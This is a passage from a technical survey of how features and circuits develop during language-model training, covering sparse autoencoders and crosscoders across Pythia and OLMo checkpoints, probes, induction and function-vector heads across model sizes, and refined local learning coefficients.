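A single run is enough to show that something can happen. If a researcher finds an induction head in one Pythia model, measures its growth and shows that removing it hurts the model's predictions, they don't need a second seed to establish those facts about that model. One run with closely spaced checkpoints can also show that one change came before another.

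Researchers need repeated runs to learn how often the change happens, how much its timing varies and whether a given run was typical. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were outliers, so someone who had trained only one model would have had a one in five chance of getting an outlier. They would have seen the loss spikes but could not have known whether such spikes were normal at that size. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate, since two outliers out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

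Comparing single runs from different suites is harder still. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that OLMo 3 got better during training at picking out very different words from a list, while Pythia did not. They attribute the difference to OLMo 3's training set, which is roughly 19 times larger. That is plausible, but the suites also differ in their text and architecture. Isolating the effect of the amount of data would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of the same text.

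Repeated runs are rare at large scale because each one requires the full training computation again. That computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The five PolyPythias sizes add up to 685 million parameters, so ten runs of each took about as much computation as a single run of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The first stage of OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters took about 20 times as much as all 50 PolyPythias runs, and repeating it with ten seeds would take about 200 times as much. A company with that much computing power would usually rather train one better model.

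According to Van der Wal and colleagues, a 2024 project by Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens each and analysed 21 checkpoints. Those checkpoints are not public. Starting several runs from one saved checkpoint and changing only the order of the remaining data would take less compute. This would show how much the data order affects later development, but all the runs would share whatever the original seed had fixed by that checkpoint.

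## Features across checkpoints: deciding what counts as the same feature

Features are harder to track across checkpoints than a benchmark score or an LLC estimate, each of which gives one number per checkpoint that researchers can plot against training time. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that represents some property of the input, such as a noun being plural. A researcher who finds a plural feature at step 1,000 and another at step 2,000 has to decide whether they are the same feature.

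Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. For an activation vector x, feature i has the activation fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). The reconstruction of x is a constant vector plus the sum of fᵢdᵢ over all features, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training makes the reconstruction accurate, while a penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. The dictionary usually has many more features than x has dimensions. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

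### Why a fixed detector fails

An SAE fitted at one checkpoint, like a probe, works less well at another because a layer's activations can rotate between the two. This rotation doesn't change the network's output as long as the weights applied to those activations rotate too.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its feature for plural nouns initially points along (1, 0). A detector takes the dot product of the activation with (1, 0) and flags a plural noun if the result is above 0.6. Later in training, the feature rotates by 60 degrees, to about (0.5, 0.87). The dot product for a plural noun falls from 1 to 0.5, so the detector no longer flags plural nouns. The network represents plurals as strongly as before, but a researcher relying on the detector would conclude that the feature had disappeared.

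If a past-tense feature started at −60 degrees and also rotated by 60 degrees, it would now point along (1, 0). The plural detector would respond to it at full strength, so the plural feature would seem to have changed meaning.

Refitting the detector at every checkpoint restores the signal, but each refit produces a new dictionary with its own numbering. The correspondence problem is deciding which entries in different dictionaries represent the same feature.

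### Starting each dictionary from the previous one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, train an SAE on the first checkpoint, then start each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one. They call the method SAE-Track, and treat feature 500 at one checkpoint as the continuation of feature 500 at the one before. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE took 300 million tokens to train and each later one at most 15 million. They used every public checkpoint up to step 22,000 and about every fifth one after that. They also studied Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and two Stanford replicas of GPT-2.

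The method assumes that activations change little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that a single training step changes them by at most an amount proportional to the learning rate. But most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes this limit roughly 1,000 times larger, and the proof does not rule out two features swapping places between checkpoints.

Features that respond to a single token, such as "century", existed from the start of training, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Many features kept changing direction after their meanings had settled, so a change in direction alone is not evidence that a feature's role has changed.

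One of their examples shows that a shared feature number does not establish that a feature has stayed the same either. At the start, the feature responded to the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "oil firm". By the end, its strongest examples all concerned companies. Whether a feature that narrows in this way is still the same feature depends partly on how "the same" is defined.

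The evidence that features form gradually comes from a progress measure. For each feature, Xu and colleagues took the passages that activated it most at the final checkpoint, 25 in a typical analysis. They then calculated how similar the activations on those passages were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with activations on random passages. The measure rose smoothly for most features. But because the passages were chosen at the final checkpoint, the measure favours groups whose activations are similar at that point, and it misses any group that formed early and later broke up. It also fell to nearly zero early in the smaller GPT-2 run, because activations on all passages, including random ones, briefly pointed in almost the same direction.

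Xu and colleagues ran two useful controls. They trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint, and its reconstruction error and sparsity were similar to those of the tracked SAE. They also tracked backwards from the final checkpoint and found the same overall pattern of formation, which makes it less likely that the early dictionaries determined the result. A stricter test would follow individual features forwards to the end and then backwards, and count how many return to the passages they started with. Xu and colleagues do not claim to track features that strictly. They describe SAE-Track as a study tool and explain that strict tracking fails because features can merge, checkpoints can be far apart, and even two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features.

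### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from several checkpoints at once, so there is no need to match separate dictionaries afterwards. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, the encoder combines the activations from all 32 checkpoints into one shared value per feature. Each checkpoint has its own decoder vectors for turning these values back into activations, so a feature's direction can change between checkpoints while its index in the dictionary stays the same. The paper uses the length of a feature's decoder vector, called the decoder norm, as the feature's strength at that checkpoint. If a feature does not help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the sparsity penalty shrinks its norm there towards zero.

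Training one crosscoder on many checkpoints takes a lot of memory. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, and the model's activations have 768 dimensions. With separate encoder and decoder weights for 32 checkpoints, that comes to about 4.8 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the model itself.

Ge and colleagues found that some features already existed in the untrained network. These weakened around step 128, recovered, and then gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that depend on the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features involved in induction appeared mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. For 100 features that another language model had rated for complexity, the correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was 0.31, so complex features tended to peak later,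 with many exceptions.

The paper also reports that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, with the directions before and after almost perpendicular. A fixed detector would lose nearly all its signal, compared with half in the two-dimensional example. However, features that form around step 1,000 are very weak before then, so their earlier directions may be mostly noise. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are also almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. The result would be more convincing if it held for features that were strong both before and after the turn.

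In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used only two or three checkpoints per crosscoder. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion parameters, using 16,384 features. For Pythia, they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, because the model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between the first and the third. Early features tended to detect particular tokens or word endings, while later ones detected broader classes, such as plural nouns for people. New features appeared even after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, features shared across languages replaced some features for single languages.

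Choosing checkpoints where behaviour changes saves computation, but it cannot show that features change less at other times. The crosscoder's reconstructions were also worse for later checkpoints. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with those reconstructed by a three-checkpoint crosscoder, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. A rise of 0.54 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 42%. Part of the difference arises because an undertrained model predicts less well to begin with, so replacing its activations does less damage. But the crosscoder also missed much of what the final model used, so some late features may be absent from the results.

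### How a dictionary can hide or invent development

A shared dictionary favours persistent features. Suppose two features are equally strong and equally common when present, but one exists at all 32 checkpoints and the other at only two. Adding the persistent feature to the dictionary can reduce the total error 16 times as much. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training will tend to leave out the short-lived one.

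Ge and colleagues found that most newly formed features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is strong persistence, because with their checkpoint spacing a feature that starts after step 2,000 cannot reach 60%. But a crosscoder biased towards persistent features would produce the same result. As a control, they trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint and found that the crosscoder explained about as much of the variance with similar sparsity. That rules out a large overall loss, but the crosscoder could still miss a modest number of short-lived features without much effect on the average. A direct test would check whether short-lived features from the separate SAEs are less likely than others to have a match in the crosscoder.

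Sharing can also make a feature seem to appear earlier than it does. The crosscoder computes a feature's activation from all the checkpoints together, so the final model's activations can turn on a plural-noun feature even if an early model doesn't represent plurals. The early checkpoint's decoder can then learn the average early activation on those nouns. With 100 equally common nouns whose early activations are unrelated, this average is about a tenth as long as a single noun's activation, and with four nouns it is about half as long. An early decoder norm may therefore reflect only that the early model represents different words differently, especially when the feature is tied to a few words.

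Ge and colleagues checked the decoder norms by training probes on each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports using the norm as a measure of how easily a feature can be decoded. But the labels for the probes came from the same shared activations, so information from later checkpoints can still affect the measurements for earlier ones.

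A large dictionary may also split one continuing feature into several. In the crosscoder with 98,304 features, Ge and colleagues found three that responded to long passages with repeated text. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly and covered a different part of training. A count of feature births and deaths would include three births and at least two deaths, though the model had some feature of this kind throughout. As the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 features, the number of similar features increased, but almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. Ge and colleagues call such cases rare and suggest that the split reflects small, real changes in when the feature is active. Even if they are right, the number of changes counted depends on the size of the dictionary.

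Dead features, which never activate on the test data, cause similar errors. If a feature stops activating at one checkpoint and returns at the next, the network may have changed, or the SAE may have temporarily represented the same signal with another entry. A feature for a rare word can also look dead if the sample doesn't contain that word. Xu and colleagues exclude dead and barely active features. Bayazit and colleagues report fewer than 20 dead features for most of their crosscoders, but an average of 425 out of 16,384 for the one that compared OLMo at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens.

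Finally, the features in a dictionary depend on the random seed used to train it. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the main failings of SAEs, along with dead, duplicated and split features. Bayazit and colleagues trained every crosscoder with three seeds and averaged the reconstruction statistics, which tests whether the dictionaries are equally accurate but not whether they contain the same features. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on two other Pythia-160M runs and a GPT-2 run, on a different text collection, and with 16 checkpoints instead of 32. The overall pattern around step 1,000 held each time. These controls support claims about features as a population much better than claims about when any one feature first appears. To support a claim about one feature, researchers could train several crosscoders on the same checkpoints and report how much the step of first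 appearance varies among matching features.

### Testing which coordinates are sufficient

Another approach is to ask at each checkpoint which parts of an activation the model needs, without trying to follow individual features. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, did this for seven models: three Pythia models, OLMo-1B, and three models that learn by filling in masked words. For each one they used eight checkpoints and the outputs of six MLP layers. The procedure has four steps:

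1. Split the layer's activations into coordinates with a standard method such as singular value decomposition. They used four methods, none of them an SAE.
2. Give each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and train these weights to preserve some target while paying a penalty of 0.001 times their sum.
3. Rebuild the activation from the weighted coordinates and put it back into the model.
4. Measure how much the model's predictions change on new text.

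The typical mask kept 73.0% of the available weight when the target was the activation itself, but only 6.6% when the target was the model's prediction. In the second case, accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, even though the rebuilt activations were barely closer to the originals than a constant average would be (an error of 0.959, on a scale where the average scores 1). Most of the variation in these layers therefore had little effect on the prediction.

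The gap between 73.0% and 6.6% partly reflects the penalty. Keeping every coordinate costs 0.001 times their number, whatever the target, but the two targets use different units. Larger models also have more coordinates and so pay more to keep them all:

| Model | Coordinates | Penalty for keeping all | Kept to preserve activations | Kept to preserve predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 257 | 0.26 | 84.2% | 46.6% |
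| Pythia-160M | 385 | 0.39 | 75.2% | 22.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 513 | 0.51 | 64.9% | 10.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 1,025 | 1.03 | 20.8% | 0.6% |

If removing a layer's output raised the prediction loss by only 0.1, a mask for OLMo-1B that kept nothing would do better than one that kept everything. The falling percentages need not mean that larger models rely on a smaller share of their coordinates. Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one penalty and did not adjust it for the number of coordinates.

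The test also replaces only one MLP output at a time, while the rest of the information flows around that layer. In ModernCamemBERT, 31% of the masks for preserving predictions had no coordinate with a weight above one half. A mask this small may mean that the layer hardly matters, rather than that the model relies heavily on a few coordinates. Replacing the layer's output with its average would be a good baseline for telling these explanations apart.

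Bernas and colleagues did make one comparison across time, by learning a map from each checkpoint's coordinates to the final checkpoint's. Mapping the final checkpoint to itself should be the easiest case, so its mapped coordinates should preserve the final model's predictions better than the earliest checkpoint's do. This held for two of the decomposition methods. For the other two, the final checkpoint did worse than the earliest in most of the seven models (five for one method and six for the other). The scores therefore probably reflect how well the map was fitted more than how long the features lasted.

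They do not say when features form or claim to follow individual ones. They also used only one seed per model, and their Pythia checkpoints begin at step 1,000, or step 10,000 for the 410-million-parameter model. By then, the early changes that Ge and colleagues describe had begun.

### Present, decodable and used

Researchers can mean at least three things when they say that a feature has formed:

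| The feature is | Typical evidence | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Its decoder norm has risen | Later checkpoints can help to define it |
| Decodable | A probe can read the property from the activations | The model may never use what the probe reads |
| Used | Removing it makes the prediction worse | A backup can hide its use, or the removal can create an unnatural activation |

Bayazit and colleagues compared how strongly each feature was present at a checkpoint with how much the model used it. They measured presence by the feature's decoder norm, and use by estimating how much setting the feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. For both measures, they calculated each checkpoint's share of the total. Some features differed greatly in importance between checkpoints with similar accuracy. One Pythia feature for the token "man" had 52% of its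 effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion.

To check the estimates, they removed the ten most important features for each of four grammar tasks, one at a time. In Pythia, the relative effect of these removals had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the estimated effects and 0.787 with the decoder norms. The estimates' advantage is unsurprising, because they approximate the intervention used to judge them. A more informative result is that the norms' correlation was only 0.316 on one task when comparing the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens. Grammatical agreement was developing during this period, so the norms were a poor guide to feature use while it developed.

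Decodability can also come later than another sign of learning. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They trained probes and subtracted the score of a control probe trained on random word labels, which removes the part due to memorizing words. They then measured how sensitive the loss was to the directions the probes had found.

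Activations in Pythia-1B have 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction receives on average 1/2,048 of the squared gradient. A direction that receives 1/512 has four times that average, so its score is 2, the base-2 logarithm of 4. Subtracting the control probe's score gives the "Concept Energy". Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

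Using different rules to date the two curves complicates this comparison. Dating the energy curve by its peak rather than its steepest rise makes its date later, but using the first of several peaks makes it earlier. Applying the same rule to both curves would give a clearer test. Some properties also had later peaks, so a single date can miss renewed pressure on a feature that a probe has long been able to read.

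Behaviour gives yet another date for when a feature appears, because the model has to turn its internal state into a choice of token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the readout, the final matrix, which scores each possible token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the model's final hidden state. At step 1,000, after the words "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B preferred "is" to "are". Replacing its readout with the finished model's, while keeping the hidden state the same, switched the preference to "are". Probes could also decode whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own readout expressed it.

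They checked the probes against the untrained model, the prompt's tokens alone and random inputs. They also found that Pythia's readout reorganized between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, the same early period in which many developmental studies report transitions.

He and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the readout matrix can affect when an ability appears in a model's output, even if the information is already available inside the model. They trained three 31-million-parameter models from the same initial weights and on the same data, but with different learning rates for the readout. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and shortened the delay between a property becoming decodable and the model expressing it, with little effect on the final loss. There was only one run per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

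## Induction heads: whether a small-model finding holds in larger models

Most developmental findings come from small models, but researchers usually want to understand large ones. Among these findings, induction heads have the best record of holding up in larger models. Saying that they transfer could mean that larger models also contain them, form them at the same point in the order in which mechanisms appear, form them after the same number of steps or tokens, or rely on them as much. There is good evidence that larger models contain induction heads, fair evidence that the order is the same, and poor evidence that the timing or importance is the same.

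### The 34 models of 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers with one to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters, each trained once. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. The gap was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model's typical probability for the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never developed them and gained little from the extra context.

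Two things happening together is weak evidence that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer for information about the previous token. In the "smeared key" models, every head could mix each position's key with the previous one:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1},

where k_j is the key at position j and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that one-layer models had lacked a way to match on the previous token. However, the paper presents smeared-key models only with one and two layers.

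The strongest evidence comes from removing attention heads from trained models, which the researchers did more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no such experiments for their full-scale models, and graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Models | Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Induction heads do most of it |
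|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Even the correlation is less precise for the large models. The small models had 200 checkpoints each, while the full-scale models had 14 or 15, mostly at doublings of the step count. Each full-scale model had a checkpoint at 2.15 billion tokens, and the next came at 4.3 billion, or somewhat later in the two largest models. So at most one checkpoint per large model lies inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. These checkpoints are enough to show that the heads and the ability both appeared early, but not that they appeared suddenly or at the same moment.

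### Existence: the same behaviour, sometimes with different parts

Every model in the study with more than one layer had induction heads, but "induction head" here means any head that attends and copies correctly in a behavioural test on a repeated random sequence. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that passed this test did more than copy. One translated between English, French and German. On random text, it attended to the right place about as reliably as a literal copying head, but its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copying head.

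The circuit that produces induction can also differ between models. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head passes on the position where the current token last occurred, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one. Finding induction behaviour in a new model therefore does not show that the model has the circuit researchers reverse-engineered in two-layer models.

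Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested a whole circuit more closely, across sizes and throughout training. They used Pythia models and four simple tasks. In one of them, the model has to continue a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". The circuit for this task works in three steps:

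1. Induction heads, with help in most models from heads that detect duplicate tokens, register that "Tom" has occurred before.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

The heads that filled these roles changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" and helps with another of the tasks, faded late in training as a different head took over. The model's performance remained steady, but anyone tracking only one head would have concluded that the mechanism had disappeared.

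To check whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect each step of the circuit accounted for at successive checkpoints. In all the models they tested, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were stable and generally above 50%, or 70% for the last step. This is the best evidence that a circuit found in one small model describes larger ones. But if a step accounts for 50% of the effect, heads outside the described circuit account for the other half, and a test built around a known algorithm will not show what those heads do. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models can learn, which makes transfer more likely. They warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which have more possible solutions.

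Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the earlier continuation repeated at least 30% of the time, but not at 10% or 20%. When the continuation repeated 10% of the time, they never formed, however common recurrences were. On ordinary web text, they formed unless the model saw 16 or fewer tokens at a time. Because ordinary text is so repetitive, it is unsurprising that induction heads appear in models of every size.

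### Order: what forms before what

In Pythia models of most sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. The circuit may partly explain this order, because name-mover heads can choose the right name only with information that comes from induction heads through the inhibition heads. If so, the order is likely to hold in larger models, as long as they use the same circuit.

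Function-vector heads, which were identified later, have a less obvious connection to induction heads. They carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, if a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and then names one more country, the task is "give the capital". If researchers average a head's output over many such prompts and insert it while the model processes a prompt with scrambled answers, the model becomes more likely to give the right capital. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, some, but not all, of the heads with the largest such effect were induction heads.

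Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. These timings are rough because there were so few checkpoints, but the order was the same in all seven models. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads.

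Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the same heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is spread over more uses. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. But the stepping-stone account doesn't explain function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. The obvious experiment is to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. Without that experiment, it remains possible that function-vector heads form later simply because their mechanism is harder to learn.

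These results come from models of different sizes trained on the same text, and the order in which mechanisms form may change with the text. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added an artificial comparison task to the training data of OLMo models at different frequencies. How early a model learned the task, relative to arithmetic tasks already in the data, depended on how common it was. Two independent mechanisms could therefore form in the opposite order in a company's model just because its training data contain more code or less dialogue.

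### Timing: steps, tokens and the shape of the curve

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a constant. The two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages formed its induction heads between about 0.85 and 1.7 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size and the context size (the number of tokens in each training sequence) and fitted a formula for the step at which the heads begin to form:

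step ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context size. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%, because each step now uses twice as many. So the same change makes induction heads form earlier by one clock and later by the other. A claim that they form "at the same time" in two models means little unless it names the clock and both models used similar batches.

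Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. But Aoyama and colleagues trained only the models up to 350 million parameters themselves. The larger ones were Pythia models, which all used the same batch and context sizes. The formula predicts that their heads begin to form at about step 390, and the nearest public checkpoints are at steps 256 and 512, so even a considerable effect of size could go unnoticed. The shared settings could also explain why Tigges and colleagues found such similar timing across Pythia models.

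The formula is much less accurate for the 2022 models. Those used about a million tokens per step and a context of 8,192 tokens, so it predicts that induction heads start to form at about 375 million tokens. The reported window starts at more than six times that number. One likely reason is that the formula omits the learning rate, which was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens in the small 2022 models. The context was also four times as long as the longest one in the main experiments of Aoyama and colleagues. The formula may be useful for planning runs similar to theirs, but it is not a reliable way to estimate when induction heads form in a frontier training run.

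The sharpness of the change might also differ between models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied the cause of this sharpness in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial task. Each input showed two images with arbitrary labels, then repeated one image, whose label the model had to give. For a long time the model only guessed between the two labels. Then its accuracy rose quickly from 50% to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

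Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they supplied the correct output of some parts of the circuit throughout training so that the model had to learn only the rest. When they supplied the first layer's output, the loss still dropped sharply, but this took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When the model had to learn only to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau, and it fell nearly as smoothly when the model had to learn only to match the images. They concluded that the sharp change came from the interaction of three parts, which pass on information about the previous token, match, and copy. None of them helps much until the others work, as in the earlier example of a network that multiplies two parameters.

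Barez and colleagues summarize this study differently, as showing that many heads form gradually and that the sharp transition is their sum. The heads' contributions to the finished model were additive, but this doesn't explain the sharpness. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one head in its second layer, the loss still dropped sharply, though later. The components that form gradually are parts of the circuit, and they do so when the other parts are already in place.

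The three parts also responded to different properties of the data. More kinds of image delayed the matching, and more labels delayed the copying. If the same holds for text, a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads by making copying harder. This is another reason not to assume that induction heads form at the same point in training in a larger model as in a small one.

### Importance: which heads the behaviour depends on

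Olsson and colleagues considered their case for the importance of induction heads stronger for when in-context learning first appears than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the in-context learning score stays at 0.4. The score is also a poor measure of what large models gain from context. It was about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although larger models are much better at learning a new task from a few examples.

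Yin and Steinhardt measured that ability directly. They gave 12 models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with up to 7 billion parameters, ten solved examples of a task followed by a new case. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but induction heads and function-vector heads overlap in function. The strongest function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads.

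They therefore repeated the test while protecting the top 2% of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds had similar effects. Studying only that model would have given a researcher no reason to expect induction heads to matter so much less in larger ones.

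Whether this result conflicts with the 2022 paper depends on how in-context learning is measured. When the measure was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. The two papers could both be right about what they measured, and they disagree about large models only if "in-context learning" must have a single meaning.

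Knock-out experiments can also make heads look almost useless when they are backups for one another, as Singh and colleagues showed in their small transformer. Removing any one of the eight heads in its second layer reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Yet the strongest head alone achieved 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven without it. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of a model's heads at once, which makes this error less likely. But they left the top function-vector heads in place, along with any induction those heads still perform. Their experiment shows that induction heads without a strong second role are dispensable for few-shot tasks in large models, but it is weaker evidence that the models could do without induction altogether.

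### Mechanisms that small models lack

So far, the small model has at least contained the mechanism. But someone who had studied only one-layer transformers would never have found induction heads, however carefully they measured or however many seeds they trained. They could not have known that something was missing, because nothing in a one-layer model indicates what a second layer would add. Olsson and colleagues raised a similar possibility about their own large models. Other circuits that combine heads from different layers might form in the same window of training, and some might need more heads than a small model has available.

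A small model may also fail to learn a mechanism that it could represent. Huang and colleagues showed how this happens in a simple network that learns many regression tasks at once. Each task has a series of features, and a feature's "utility" is its task's share of the data multiplied by how much the feature reduces the loss on that task. A network with room for N features achieves the lowest loss by keeping the N with the highest utility.

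Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that the features of each remove losses of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The utilities are:

| Feature | Common task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| Fifth | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature, which removes about 61% of that task's loss. The smaller network could easily have represented that feature, but learning it would have raised its total loss, so more training on the same mixture would not help.

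Training dynamics make this worse. Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied a batch with enough examples of it to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks briefly learned something from each of these batches, then lost it as updates from the common tasks overwrote it. Wider networks retained enough to build on when the next one came. In a narrow network, a checkpoint saved just after such a batch could contain a feature missing from the checkpoints before and after it.

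They then tested the idea in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text, comparison and modular addition, using 100 randomly chosen tokens as symbols. Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples. They also did better on pairs that were not in the training data, so they had not just memorized answers. Only larger models trained on modular addition often enough showed grokking on it.

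Huang and colleagues also looked for interference in the gradients. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they compared the update from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The fluctuation matters more than the average, since a steady positive similarity would help the small model learn the task. The evidence fits their explanation, but it comes from one task and a few sizes. They do not claim that interference is the only reason larger models learn more, and did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters.

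This account also helps explain why findings about induction heads in small models have carried over so well to larger ones. Text is full of repetition, so a circuit that exploits it has high utility, and even a tiny model will devote some of its capacity to it. The abilities that safety researchers most want to anticipate, such as planning a cyberattack, are probably much rarer in the data and need more features. Success with induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well small models will predict those abilities.

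Researchers could make a rare ability common in a small model's training data and study the mechanism there. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may sometimes teach it more efficiently than using a larger model. But researchers would need to know which ability to add, so they couldn't use this method to discover one that nobody has thought of. They would also have to check that the large model uses the same mechanism, because changing a network's width sometimes changed which algorithm it used for modular addition.

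## Billion-parameter models and frontier training runs: what has been measured

If small models are a poor guide to the rarer abilities of large ones, researchers have to measure the large ones directly. When they say a method "scales", they may mean that it runs on a network with billions of parameters, or that it can measure how such a network changes during training. The second is much harder, and researchers measured the largest model discussed below at only one checkpoint.

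### Refined LLCs of single attention heads

The LLC is one number for a whole network, so a change in it doesn't reveal which part of the network changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduces a version for one component and one kind of data:

1. Choose a component, such as an attention head, and hold every other parameter at its value in the checkpoint.
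2. Choose the data, either the ordinary training text or something narrower, such as computer code.
3. Run the sampler as usual, but let it move only the component's parameters and compute the loss only on the chosen data.
4. Multiply the average rise in loss by nβ, as for the ordinary LLC.

A high value means that the head's weights must be set precisely to keep the loss on that data low.
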